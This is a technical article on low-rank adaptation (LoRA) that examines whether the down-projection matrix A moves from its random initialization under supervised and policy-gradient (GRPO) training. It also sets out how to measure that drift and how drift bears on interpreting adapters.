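# LoRA's down-projection matrix under policy-gradient reinforcement learning

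## LoRA's two matrices and the two ways of training them

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large neural network without changing its original weights. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published it in 2021, and it has become a standard way to adapt language models on modest hardware. LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a large weight matrix and trains only those two. The down-projection A starts with random values, and the up-projection B starts at zero. After supervised training, A often still resembles the random matrix it began as, and several groups have found that they can leave it untrained with little loss in performance. There is much less evidence about training by reward, where a model learns from a score on its own answers.

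### The two factors

A language model consists largely of linear layers. Each takes a vector x of d_in numbers and multiplies it by a weight matrix W0 to give d_out numbers. LoRA keeps W0 fixed and works with

W = W0 + ΔW, where ΔW = (α/r)BA.

A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, usually somewhere between 1 and a few dozen, and α is a scaling constant that the user picks. The output of the layer, as in *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), is then

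y = W0x + (α/r)B(Ax).

The brackets show that A is applied first, then B. Each row of A is a direction in the input space, and Ax is a list of r numbers that measure how strongly the input points along each of those directions. Multiplying this list by B gives the change in the layer's output, which is the sum of B's columns, each weighted by the corresponding number in the list. If an input is at right angles to every row of A, the adapter doesn't change the layer's output, whatever B contains.

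For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, A and B together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. But A keeps only 16 of the 4,096 input dimensions, so one would expect the choice of those 16 to matter a good deal.

By default, A starts out random. Hugging Face's adapter library, PEFT, draws A from a Kaiming uniform distribution and sets B to zero. PyTorch's torchtune does the same, passing √5 as the initialization routine's parameter. With that value, the entries of A are uniformly distributed between −1/√d_in and 1/√d_in. Each row then has a length of about 0.58 regardless of the layer's width, and in a wide layer any two rows are nearly orthogonal. Since B is zero, ΔW is also zero, so the model is identical to the original when fine-tuning starts. A0 denotes this initial random A.

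### What supervised training does to them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on examples with known answers. The answer is a label for a classifier and a piece of text for a language model. Training a language model this way raises the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, given the tokens before it.

The best-known evidence on A's role comes from classification. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a text model with 355 million parameters, on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They then asked how alike the trained matrices were from run to run, in three situations:

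- One task, MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?), with five random seeds.
- Four tasks with a single seed, so that every run started from the same A0. The tasks were MRPC, RTE (does one sentence follow from another?), STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) and CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?).
- Those same four tasks with a fresh seed each time.

The same weight update has many factorisations, because BC and C⁻¹A have the same product as B and A for any invertible r × r matrix C. Comparing the matrices entry by entry would therefore be misleading, so Zhu and colleagues compared the subspaces they span, using a form of canonical correlation analysis. The score for A is ‖VᵀU‖²/r, the sum of the squared entries of VᵀU divided by r, where U and V are orthonormal bases of A's row space in the two runs. It is 1 when A has the same row space in both runs and 0 when the two row spaces are orthogonal.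 Two unrelated random subspaces score r/d_in on average, which is below 0.01 at rank 8 in a layer with 1,024 inputs.

Runs that shared A0 ended with similar A matrices even though they had trained on different tasks, while runs with different seeds ended with dissimilar A matrices even on the same task. The B matrices were instead similar when the task was the same and different when the task changed. Zhu and colleagues' plot across layers shows this ordering clearly, but they give no similarity values in the text to show how large the differences are.

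The comparison is also slightly indirect as evidence that A hardly moves. Two runs from the same A0 could in principle both move in a direction that all four tasks favour. The runs with different seeds make that less likely, since a strong shared tendency would have made their A matrices similar as well. The pattern of similarities also depends on the initialisation, and it reversed when Zhu and colleagues started A at zero and B at random values. Part of what the plots show therefore reflects which matrix starts at zero and has to be learned from scratch, and that part would tell us little about inputs and outputs as such.

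Freezing one factor at its random value and training the other from zero separates the two explanations better. At rank 8, ordinary LoRA averaged 87.2 over seven GLUE tasks. With A frozen at a random orthonormal matrix and only B trained, the average was 87.4. With B frozen and only A trained, it fell to 85.1, mostly because of a few tasks. On CoLA, for example, the frozen-A runs scored 67.5 and the frozen-B runs 58.7. Training A alone therefore worked less well than training B alone, even though both started from zero. On the larger Llama-2-7B, trained on the Alpaca instruction data, LoRA with a frozen random A at rank 64 reached 46.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 44.8% for ordinary LoRA at rank 32 and 43.1% for the model before tuning.

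### Why a random A can be enough

Zhu and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a single linear layer. Suppose the layer's ideal weights are W0 + D, and LoRA is trained to minimize the squared error between its outputs and the ideal outputs. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which measures how much each input direction varies and how the directions vary together. For simplicity, the scaling α/r is set to 1.

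If A is frozen at a random matrix Q with orthonormal rows, the best B is

B⋆ = DΣQᵀ(QΣQᵀ)⁻¹.

This is ordinary regression, with the r numbers Qx as predictors and B⋆ as the coefficients that best predict the desired change in output. Σ appears in the formula because regression uses correlations between directions. If a direction that Q misses tends to vary with one that Q captures, B can use the captured direction in place of the missing one.

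If B is frozen at a random matrix U with orthonormal columns, the best A is

A⋆ = UᵀD.

This solution for A does not depend on Σ. A copies the part of D that lies in the r output directions of U, and training cannot recover the rest. On average, U captures a fraction r/d_out of the wanted output change, or 0.4% for rank 16 and 4,096 outputs. Zhu and colleagues use these two results to prove that, for random Q and U, the error with A frozen is no larger than with B frozen, with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer becomes wide compared with the rank.

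The argument is simplest when the inputs are themselves low-rank. Suppose every input lies in one r-dimensional subspace, so that x = Fn for a fixed matrix F with r columns and a short vector n. If a random matrix Q replaces the A of a trained pair A and B, the matrix QF is square and almost surely invertible, and pairing Q with the new up-projection BAF(QF)⁻¹ gives exactly the same outputs as the old pair. Q mixes the r coordinates of the input, and the new up-projection undoes the mixing. Training A therefore has no advantage in this case. Real layer inputs are never exactly low-rank, but a few directions usually carry much of their variance, so the case is still relevant in practice.

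The theorem needs a condition that its statement leaves out, though. Take a layer with equally many inputs and outputs, and let half of the input directions have variance 1 and the other half 0.1. If the needed change D depends only on the high-variance half, a frozen random A recovers about 1.8 times as much of the target as a frozen random B. If D depends only on the low-variance half, A recovers about 0.18 times as much as B, and the inequality between two traces on which the proof rests fails. This happens because a random row of A mixes all input directions, so the high-variance ones dominate. When all directions have equal variance and no correlations, freezing A and freezing B are equally bad. A frozen random A is thus a good choice when the task depends on high-variance input directions and a poor one when it depends on low-variance directions, but the mathematics doesn't determine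 which case applies to a given task.

Zhu and colleagues extend the analysis beyond squared error by looking at gradients. In multiclass logistic regression, the same calculation as a language model's final step, freezing A is equivalent to fitting the full set of labels from the projected inputs Qx, while freezing B projects the labels instead. They also prove a bound on the gap between training and test error that gets smaller as fewer parameters are trained. For a square layer, training only one matrix reduces the bound by a factor of √2. The bound treats A and B alike, so it cannot explain why A is the one to freeze.

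### How far the supervised result holds

Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026) report a much larger set of controlled runs in *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*. They froze either A or B on singular vectors of the pretrained weight matrix, using the directions that the matrix amplifies most (the dominant band) or least (the minor band), so A is not random in their main design. Their main test is a format task in which Llama-3.2-1B has to rewrite the named entities of a sentence as one line of JSON with an unusual fixed structure, which the untuned model never manages. They chose a learning rate separately for each configuration and averaged over eight seeds.

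At rank 2, the runs with a frozen A got 77.08% of the test items right when A came from the dominant band and 78.32% when it came from the minor one. The runs with a frozen B got 64.96% and 57.92% for the same two bands. A LoRA with both matrices trained, and about as many trainable parameters as the frozen-B runs, reached 80.07%. Training A therefore added roughly two or three points on this task, and training B added far more. The frozen-A runs had more trainable parameters than the others, because some layers have more outputs than inputs, but they still did better than the frozen-B runs when Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth gave the latter 9 to 30% more parameters than the frozen-A runs.

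They also froze A at its usual random initialisation and trained only B. On the format task and on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, this beat freezing B and training A by 9.6 to 18.4 points, so the advantage did not come from the singular vectors.

The advantage depends strongly on rank. The table gives accuracy with A frozen minus accuracy with B frozen, in points, with the dominant band first and the minor band second.

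| Rank | Format task, Llama-3.2-1B | OpenBookQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +29.9 / +28.6 | +8.7 / +8.4 |
| 2 | +12.1 / +20.4 | +8.6 / +10.1 |
| 4 | +8.1 / +9.8 | +9.1 / +8.4 |
| 8 | +6.7 / +4.8 | +7.2 / +7.3 |
| 32 | +0.2 / +1.4 | +1.2 / +2.6 |
| 64 | +1.4 / +1.1 | +1.4 / +1.0 |

In these runs, the intervals at ranks 32 and 64 all include zero. Above rank 8, the advantage of freezing A over freezing B remains mostly on the minor band, and on OpenBookQA the choice of band then seems to matter more than the choice of factor. The advantage narrows because freezing B hurts less at these ranks, which does not count against freezing A.

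Longer training affected the two tasks differently. On the format task, the gap was still 10.8 and 16.5 points after sixteen times as many steps. On OpenBookQA, with four times the budget, accuracy with A frozen on the dominant band fell from 53.25% to 46.73% while accuracy with B frozen rose from 44.65% to 48.48%, closing the gap. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth suspect overfitting but did not test for it. The OpenBookQA result complicates applying the supervised result to long runs of another kind, because most of the evidence for freezing A comes from short runs (49 steps in the main OpenBookQA runs, 274 in the format task).

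Three further results address whether there is a better A than the one a run starts with. Freezing A on the input directions that a fully trained adapter ends with raised accuracy on the format task by 3.85 points over the dominant band, so a good A exists and training finds something like it. On the same task, a free LoRA with a larger learning rate for B than for A beat the frozen A by 3 points, which suggests that comparisons with ordinary LoRA slightly favor the frozen version. Freezing A on directions that the task's inputs hardly use did 15 points worse than freezing B, although two collapsed runs out of eight inflate that figure.

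The last result fits the role of input variance in the linear theory, but the theory as a whole predicts poorly. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth used it to predict the size of the gap between the two kinds of freezing, and over 40 configurations the rank correlation between prediction and measurement was −0.36, which has the wrong sign. There is good evidence that a random A usually suffices in short supervised runs, but the reason is not settled. All but one of the runs discussed here are supervised. The exception uses reinforcement learning and belongs with the other experiments that freeze A while training on a reward.

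### Training from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answer instead of being given one, and the answer is then scored. When a program does the scoring, for instance by comparing the final number with a known solution or by running unit tests on code, the setting is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An episode is one sampled answer and its score, the reward R, which is often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

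The checker is not differentiable, so training cannot send a gradient back through it. Policy-gradient methods get around this by adjusting probabilities. Let π(o | q) be the probability that the model gives answer o to prompt q. The expected reward is the sum over all possible answers of π(o | q)R(o). Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of the expected reward is

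∇J = E[R(o) ∇log π(o | q)],

where E stands for the average over answers that the model itself samples. In practice one samples a handful, computes for each the change of weights that would make it more likely, and weights that change by the reward.

Subtracting a constant from all rewards doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so the average of ∇log π is zero. But it can greatly reduce the noise. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no subtraction, wrong answers contribute nothing to the gradient and every correct answer becomes more likely, even on a prompt the model nearly always gets right. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt. The difference, called the advantage, multiplies the whole gradient of that episode, so answers better than the baseline become more likely and worse ones less likely.

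Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes the baseline from other answers to the same prompt. The model samples a group of G answers, and answer i receives the advantage

Adv_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Four sampled answers are enough to see what this does.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
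|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A lone correct answer gets a large positive advantage, and the three wrong ones split an equally large negative advantage. In the last two groups, every reward equals the mean. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so each advantage is 0 rather than 0/0, and the group gives no gradient from the reward. Such groups are common when prompts are very easy or very hard. With eight answers per prompt and a 90% chance of success on each, about 43% of groups are entirely correct.

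The full GRPO objective, which training maximises, adds two safeguards:

J = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min(ρ_it Adv_i, clip(ρ_it, 1−ε, 1+ε) Adv_i) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρ_it is the probability of its token t under the current weights divided by the probability under the weights that sampled it. At the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1. Once a ratio leaves the band between 1−ε and 1+ε in the direction the advantage favours, the clip removes the incentive to move that token's probability further, which limits how much one batch can change the model. The last term penalises distance from a reference model, usually the one training began with, and many recent recipes set β to zero. The same Adv_i multiplies every token of the answer, so a clumsy detour in a correct solution gets the same push as the step that solved the problem.

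SFT and policy-gradient training both use the gradient of a log-probability. SFT computes it on text from outside the model and gives every token a weight of 1, while GRPO computes it on the model's own answers and weights each answer by its advantage, which may be positive, negative or zero. LoRA works the same way with both, computing the gradients for A and B from whatever gradient reaches the layer.

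It is unclear how this affects A. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per episode, while SFT provides a target for every token, so RLVR might leave A even closer to A0 than SFT does. But RLVR runs can also be long, and small updates in a consistent direction add up. They would turn A towards the reward-relevant input directions, those along which a change to the layer's weights raises the expected reward. If the layer's inputs also vary little in those directions, a random A would capture them poorly. No published experiment appears to measure how far A moves in matched supervised and reinforcement-learning runs, so it is still an open question whether A stays at least as close to A0 under a policy gradient as under SFT, or turns towards the reward-relevant directions over long runs.

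## How to tell whether A has moved, and what can be read from it

Saying that A stays "close to random" under a policy gradient can mean three things. A may be close to A0, the matrix the run started from. It may look like a draw from the initialization distribution, whether or not it resembles A0. Or a random A may perform as well as the trained one, wherever the trained A ended up. The similarity scores of Zhu and colleagues measure closeness to A0, while their frozen-A runs measure performance, and neither result implies the other.

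### Three claims that come apart

Suppose a LoRA of rank 16 with the default initialization is applied to a layer with 1,536 inputs, the width of some 1.5-billion-parameter language models. If the task only needs the layer to respond differently along one input direction, the unit vector v, and the inputs vary equally in all directions, a frozen random A captures on average r/d_in = 16/1,536, or about 1%, of the needed change.

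Now let training add 0.1v to every row of A0. The rows have length 0.58, so the change amounts to 17% of A0, and most people would call this A close to its start. It doesn't look like a random draw, though. A random row has a component of about 0.015 along v, positive or negative, and here all sixteen rows have about 0.1 with the same sign. The additions reinforce each other when B combines the rows, while the random parts of the rows partly cancel. With the best B, this A captures

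(16 × 0.1²) / (1/3 + 16 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.32

of the needed change, where 1/3 is the squared length of a row of A0. A random A cannot replace it, even though the two differ by a small amount on the usual measure.

A can also look random when neither of the other claims holds. Suppose training replaces every row with a new one of the usual length, the new rows are nearly orthogonal to each other, and one of them points along v. If v has no special relation to the coordinate axes, the histogram of A's entries, the row lengths and the singular values all match those of a fresh draw. But A is far from A0 and captures all of the needed change instead of 1%. "Looks random" means only that A passes a particular test, and a test that doesn't involve v won't detect that a row is aligned with it.

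A good score with a frozen random A is not evidence that a trained A stays near its initial value, A0. Suppose again that all inputs lie in one r-dimensional subspace, where any random A can match the trained one exactly. The part of A0 outside the subspace receives no gradient, so weight decay gradually shrinks it. A long run could therefore leave A almost entirely inside the subspace, far from A0 and nothing like a random draw.

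### Measures and their chance values

The table gives four measures for the same layer, with 1,536 inputs and rank 16. All norms are Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries).

| Measure | Formula | If A = A0 | If A is a fresh random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | ‖A − A0‖ / ‖A0‖ | 0 | 1.41 |
| Cosine with A0 | ⟨A, A0⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖A0‖) | 1 | 0 ± 0.006 |
| Row-space similarity | ‖QQ0ᵀ‖² / r | 1 | 0.010 |
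| Overlap with 16 chosen directions V | ‖AV‖ / ‖A‖ | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Drift includes changes in scale as well as direction. If weight decay halves A without changing its direction, the drift is 0.5 and the cosine is still 1. The cosine, in which ⟨A, A0⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, ignores scale but is not very sensitive to small changes in direction. When the change is at right angles to A0, the cosine is 1/√(1 + drift²), which is about 0.985 for a drift of 0.17 and still 0.71 for a drift of 1. The example with v shows that what the adapter can do can change a lot even when the cosine is 0.98.

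Zhu and colleagues used row-space similarity to compare runs, and the same score can be used to compare A with A0. The rows of Q and Q0 are orthonormal bases of the row spaces of A and A0. The singular values of QQ0ᵀ are the cosines of the r principal angles between these spaces, and the score is the average of the squared cosines. Reporting all the angles is better than reporting only this average, which can hide a change in a single direction. In the example with v, fifteen of the sixteen angles are close to zero and the score is 0.98, even though the direction that matters for the task has turned by about 35°.

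An angle between high-dimensional subspaces also has to be compared with the angle expected by chance. The sixteen principal angles between two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 1,536-dimensional space have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.10, which corresponds to 84°, and the smallest is around 79°. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), which compares the internal features of adapted and original models, reports principal angles of about 74° at every rank and concludes that the adapters produce geometrically separate representations. These are not angles between A and A0, but they too could indicate either separation or a slight alignment, depending on the angles between random subspaces of the same dimensions.

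The overlap measure instead shows how much of A lies in a separately chosen set of directions, given by the orthonormal columns of a d_in × k matrix V. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the top or bottom r right singular vectors of the pretrained weight matrix, which are the input directions that matrix amplifies most or least. V could also be an estimate of the reward-relevant directions.

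By symmetry, a random row of A has on average 1/d_in of its squared length along any one direction, so k directions hold k/d_in of it and the overlap expected by chance is about √(k/d_in). For k = r = 16 and 1,536 inputs, this is √(16/1536) ≈ 0.10. This chance value halves in a layer with four times as many inputs, so an average over layers of different widths needs a baseline averaged in the same way. In one layer of this size, the overlap of a random A varies by about 0.005 from draw to draw, so a value of 0.12 would be hard to attribute to chance. But an A still at its initial value A0 and a freshly drawn A both give about 0.10, so an overlap at the chance value cannot show whether A has moved.

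Drift has one more weakness, which matters a good deal here. It gives every input direction equal weight, whereas the real inputs of a layer favor some directions heavily. Suppose that the whole change in A lies along one direction, and consider an input that points that way. The random matrix A0 responds to it with a vector of size about ‖A0‖/√d_in, while the change A − A0 responds with the full drift times ‖A0‖. The ratio of the two responses is

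drift × √d_in,

or about 2 for a drift of only 5% in a layer with 1,536 inputs. On such an input, what A has learned outweighs what it started with, although A has barely moved on paper. Real inputs are more varied than this, so 2 is an upper limit. Still, anyone who reports drift should also report the size of (A − A0)x relative to A0x on real inputs, and the two numbers could well support different conclusions.

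### What the weight update leaves open

Replacing A with RA and B with BR⁻¹, for an invertible matrix R, leaves the weight update unchanged but can change some of the measures a lot. If R is a random rotation and A has otherwise stayed at A0, the drift jumps from 0 to around 1.4 and the cosine falls to around 0, while the row-space similarity stays at 1. A large drift therefore doesn't by itself show that a layer uses new input directions. A rotation doesn't change the overlap ‖AV‖/‖A‖, but if R multiplies one row of A by ten, that row dominates the result. The measure ‖QV‖/√r avoids this problem and has the same chance value.

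Above rank 1, then, the update determines A's row space (provided B has full rank) but not its individual rows. Asking what each of A's sixteen rows detects is therefore asking about a basis that the finished model doesn't depend on. At rank 1, R is a single number, so the direction of A's only row is determined up to sign, which is one reason rank-1 adapters appeal to people who want to interpret them.

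A training run starts from one pair of factors and changes them step by step rather than applying arbitrary rotations, and the choice of starting factors affects the course of training. Liao and Yu (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates*, give an example with PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts both factors from the leading singular components of the pretrained weights. They multiplied the starting A by a constant and divided the starting B by the same constant, which leaves their product unchanged. In single runs with a learning rate for B 4,000 times that for A, the original version reached 48.1% on arithmetic problems, and the better of two rescaled versions reached 73.8%. Drift is thus a meaningful property of a run, though not of the resulting weight update.

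The singular value decomposition of BA is a common way to avoid the ambiguity. Its right singular vectors don't change with R, and they form a basis of the row space, ordered by how strongly the update acts on each direction. This gives a definite basis, but it doesn't identify where the directions came from.

### The part of the update that comes from the seed

Writing A as A0 + (A − A0) and multiplying by B gives

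BA = BA0 + B(A − A0).

However much B learns, every input direction in BA0 is a combination of the rows of A0, which were drawn at random before training. Training B can produce useful combinations of those rows and map them to complex output changes, but only B(A − A0) can add an input direction outside their span.

At the first step, B is still zero, so A receives no gradient. Plain gradient descent moves B to −ηG0A0ᵀ, where η is the learning rate, G0 is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, and A0 is the initial value of A. Leaving out the constant α/r, the first weight update is therefore −ηG0A0ᵀA0. Zhang and colleagues use the size of this update to argue that orthonormal rows keep early RLVR steps small. When the rows are orthonormal, A0ᵀA0 is the projection onto A0's row space, so the update keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in that random subspace.

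When A has moved little from its random initialization A0, an interpreter can easily mistake the effect of the seed for the effect of training. In a rank-1 adapter with a drift of 0.17, the right singular vector of BA has a cosine of about 0.985 with the single row of A0. A list of the words or concepts closest to that vector could seem meaningful even though a run with another seed would produce a different vector and a different list, perhaps with equal accuracy.

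Liao and Yu measured how much of an adapter's output comes from the initial matrix A0 and how much from the change A − A0. For an input x, they call (α/r)BA0x noise and (α/r)B(A − A0)x signal. The two sum exactly to the adapter's output, whatever the optimiser. They then compared the squared lengths of the two parts, which add up to the squared length of the whole output once a cross term is included to account for the parts reinforcing or cancelling each other. The table gives the shares, in percent, after three epochs of supervised training on 10,000 mathematics problems, averaged over three seeds. In the runs with a small start, the standard deviation of A0's entries is proportional to 1/d_in rather than the usual 1/√d_in.

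| Model and start | BA0 part | B(A − A0) part | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, usual start | 117.2 | 4.9 | −22.1 |
| Llama 3-8B, usual start | 117.4 | 8.1 | −25.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, small start | 3.1 | 85.9 | +11.1 |
| Llama 3-8B, small start | 1.5 | 90.4 | +8.1 |

With the usual initialization, the BA0 part exceeds 100% because the learned change in A partly cancels it. Measured by length rather than squared length, that change contributes about a fifth as much as the BA0 part in the smaller model and a quarter as much in the larger one. This imbalance appeared within the first 5% of an epoch and lasted through training. These are the most direct measurements available of how far a trained adapter still depends on its seed, and they show that ordinary LoRA depends on it very heavily.

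However, "noise" is a misleading name for the BA0 part. If A stays frozen, the learned part is zero and the adapter's entire output is noise by this definition, yet frozen-A adapters perform well. Liao and Yu themselves froze A in RoBERTa, tuned only B's learning rate, and still reached high accuracy. The BA0 part has random input directions and learned outputs, and it can account for most of what the adapter does. It is noise only for the purpose of finding which inputs training made important.

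In the runs with a small start, the learned change in A dominates, but the adapters aren't necessarily better. In separate runs with five seeds, Llama 3-8B reached 76.35% on arithmetic with the usual start and 76.42% with the small one when α/r was 1. The small start did better at large values of α/r and at extreme learning-rate ratios, where the usual one became unstable. So at ordinary settings, two adapters can be about equally accurate even if one probably gets most of its input directions from the seed and the other from training.

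In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the small A0 is 64 times smaller than the usual one, so the same absolute change in A gives 64 times the drift. Comparing drift between SFT and reinforcement learning would therefore require the same scale of A0 and comparable learning rates for A in both.

In Liao and Yu's theory, if successive updates to A keep pointing the same way on a given input, the squared length of the BA0 part relative to the learned part falls with the square of both the number of steps and A's learning rate. In a long run, the learned part would eventually become larger than the BA0 part. But the consistency of the updates is an assumption, and in their minibatch measurements the alignment between A's updates and the inputs varied by module and training stage. All their language-model runs are supervised, and they name reinforcement learning as a next step. The theory therefore supports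 the idea that a long run could turn A towards task directions, but it doesn't show that this happens in any reward-trained run.

### What helps in practice

The simplest precaution is to save A0, which takes up 49 kilobytes per layer in 16-bit numbers for rank 16 and 1,536 inputs. Saving the seed may also work, but only if the library creates the same layers in the same order with the same random-number generator. Anyone who merges the adapter into the model and discards the factors can no longer subtract A0 from the trained A, but can still recover the row space of BA from the merged and original weights and compare it with the row space of A0.

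Subtracting A0 makes small changes much easier to see. If A drifts by 5%, entirely within sixteen chosen directions V, the overlap of A with V rises only from 0.102 to about 0.113, while the overlap of A − A0 with V is 1. The right singular vectors of B(A − A0) are better still to examine, since B may give little weight to a row of A that has moved.

Another test is to reset A to A0, keep the trained B, and evaluate the model again. If the score holds, the run didn't need A to move, however far it drifted. A lower score is harder to interpret, because B has adapted to the trained A, and training with A frozen from the start might have worked as well. From the shares that Liao and Yu report, we can roughly predict the effect of a reset on their supervised adapters. For a given layer input, the output would be about 8% longer than before, and its cosine with the original output would be about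 0.98 in the smaller model and 0.97 in the larger. The difference is small, but it occurs in every layer, and only the evaluation can show whether it changes the model's behaviour.

A's effect depends on its inputs, so it is useful to run the adapter on real text. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studies adapters in models that learn a general trait from narrow training data and show it elsewhere. It recorded the vector that a LoRA layer added at each of 40 tokens, 20 from a description of the battle of Trafalgar and 20 from a training example. In all but one of the tasks plotted together, nearly every pair of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1. The layer was in effect adding multiples of one fixed vector, even on text unrelated to the task.

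Examining the weights alone would not have revealed this result, which is more informative about B than about A. Layer inputs often share a large component across tokens. A random A0 would map that component to roughly the same r numbers for every token, and a trained B could map those numbers to the required vector. An adapter that always pushes the model in one direction therefore doesn't need to learn any input directions.

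Interpretability researchers often use sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* finds that autoencoders trained on the original model reconstruct the contributions of adapters poorly, and proposes training separate ones for the adapter. An audit that relies on the original model's features could therefore miss what fine-tuning added.

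### A rank-1 reasoning adapter

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* is the most detailed attempt to read A's directions in a reasoning model. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained an adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct for five epochs on 1,000 written-out solutions by DeepSeek R1. They used SFT rather than reinforcement learning, although R1 itself was trained with reinforcement learning. The adapter raised the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% for training all the weights. On two other benchmarks, it closed 86 to 90% of the gap between the original model and full training.

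Ward and colleagues adapted seven weight matrices in each layer, 448 in all. Each A has one row, so it produces one number per token. For each row, they collected the 64 passages with the highest values and had a language model describe what those passages shared. It classified 22% of the rows as having one clear meaning, roughly the same rate as for neurons of the original model. One row responded to the word "Wait", and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. The rows responded to mathematical symbols, answers and phrases that steer reasoning more often than the neurons did. When a sparse autoencoder was trained on all 448 numbers together, 62% of its features were rated clear.

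Using real activations and rank 1 avoids two of the problems above, but the problem of the seed remains. Ward and colleagues compare their rows with trained neurons, not with A0 or other random directions. A random direction can also give high values on a recognisable group of tokens, because activations aren't spread evenly, and the passages all came from reasoning text. So the descriptions may be accurate without showing that training made each row respond as it does. The greater frequency of reasoning-related categories hints at some learning in A, but a random row might show it too.

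Their causal tests don't isolate A's effect. When they removed components, they found that the adapters in the feed-forward blocks matter more than those in the attention blocks, and that layers 44 to 46 and 62 have the largest effects. But removing a component deletes both B and A. When they instead added individual directions to the model's activations, they needed more than 50 times the normal strength to get a noticeable effect, and they call the results inconclusive.

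A fairly easy control would be to run the same procedure on A0, with the same passages and the same language model as judge. If the row that responds to "Wait" already did so before training, then B was trained to use a direction that A0 contained by chance. If the response appears only in A, it came from training. Repeating the comparison on an adapter trained by GRPO would give direct evidence on whether a reward turns A towards particular inputs, and the supervised result can't replace that evidence.

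## How the policy gradient reaches A, and how far the optimiser moves it

Backpropagation turns the rewards of a batch into a gradient for A, and the optimiser uses that gradient to update A. The gradient is small at the start of training because B is still close to zero. But the size of a gradient has little effect on the size of the updates made by Adam, the usual optimiser, so how far A can move depends largely on the learning rate and the number of steps.

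### The gradient at the layer

Take one linear layer and a batch of N sampled answers. For answer i and position t in the text, let x_it be the layer's input and let e_it be the gradient of −log π(o_i | q) with respect to the layer's output. This e_it is the output error, the direction in which a change of output would make the sampled answer less likely. Training minimises the loss −J, and the gradient of this loss with respect to the layer's full weight matrix is

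G = (1/N) Σ_i (Adv_i / |o_i|) Σ_t e_it x_itᵀ.

From here on, G is the gradient matrix, not the group size. Each term is an advantage times an output error times an input activation. The formula holds for the first step after sampling, with no KL penalty. On later steps with the same batch, the ratio ρ_it also multiplies each token's contribution, and clipped tokens contribute nothing. For SFT, every advantage is 1.

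The advantages of a group sum to zero, and this affects what gets through. Write h_i for the average contribution of answer i, so that h_i = (1/|o_i|) Σ_t e_it x_itᵀ. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the group's gradient is

G = 0.43 × (h_1 − the mean of h_2, h_3 and h_4).

In the policy gradient, anything that all four answers contribute equally cancels out, which doesn't happen in SFT. An input direction present in every answer can still matter, but only if the errors that go with it differ between the right answer and the wrong ones.

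The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples, so only its correlation with the reward gives the policy gradient a systematic part. This also makes the policy gradient noisier, with or without groups.

### From G to the two factors

With s = α/r, a small change of the factors changes the layer's weights by s(dB·A + B·dA). The resulting change in the loss is the sum of the products of matching entries of G and this matrix. Collecting the terms in dB and dA gives

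∇B = sGAᵀ and ∇A = sBᵀG.

Written out for a single row of A, with b_k for column k of B, the second formula is

∇a_k = (s/N) Σ_i (Adv_i / |o_i|) Σ_t (b_k · e_it) x_itᵀ.

The number b_k · e_it measures how much the loss would change if row k responded more strongly at that position. Gradient descent therefore turns row k towards inputs where adding b_k to the output makes good answers more likely or bad answers less likely.

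For a fixed G, ∇A is proportional to B, so A receives no gradient at the first step, when B is zero. Every row of ∇A is a weighted sum of input activations and therefore lies in their span. Liao and Yu write out the case of a single token, where each row is a multiple of x. In a real batch, the span restricts the gradient very little. A batch of 256 answers with 1,000 tokens each supplies 256,000 activations, which will usually span all 1,536 dimensions of the example layer. The more important restriction is that the gradient is small in directions where the inputs are small.

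Two steps of plain gradient descent show how the rewards start to shape A. The first moves B to −ηsG0A0ᵀ, and the second moves A to

A0 + η²s² A0 G0ᵀG1,

where G0 and G1 are the gradients at the two steps. Suppose the gradient stays the same, and let v be one of its right singular vectors, with singular value σ. Then A's response to v grows by a factor of 1 + (ηsσ)². The leading singular vectors are the reward-relevant directions, so a policy gradient does turn A towards them, but at second order. If B's response in that direction reaches 1% of the length of A0v in the first step, A's response grows by only 0.01% in the next.

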